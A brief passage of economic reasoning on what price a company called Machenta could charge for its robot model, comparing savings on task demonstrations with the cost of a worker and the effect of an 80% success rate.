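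The time saved on demonstrations would justify only a modest price for Machenta's model. At an assumed labour cost of $40 an hour, a factory with 50 new tasks a year would save about $6,700 per robot. Machenta could charge much more if its model made it worthwhile to automate jobs that factories now leave to people because each batch is too small. A person working 2,000 hours a year at the same rate costs $80,000. The robot would have to do most of that person's work to justify the higher price, but at an 80% success rate it would need nearly as much labour as it replaced.
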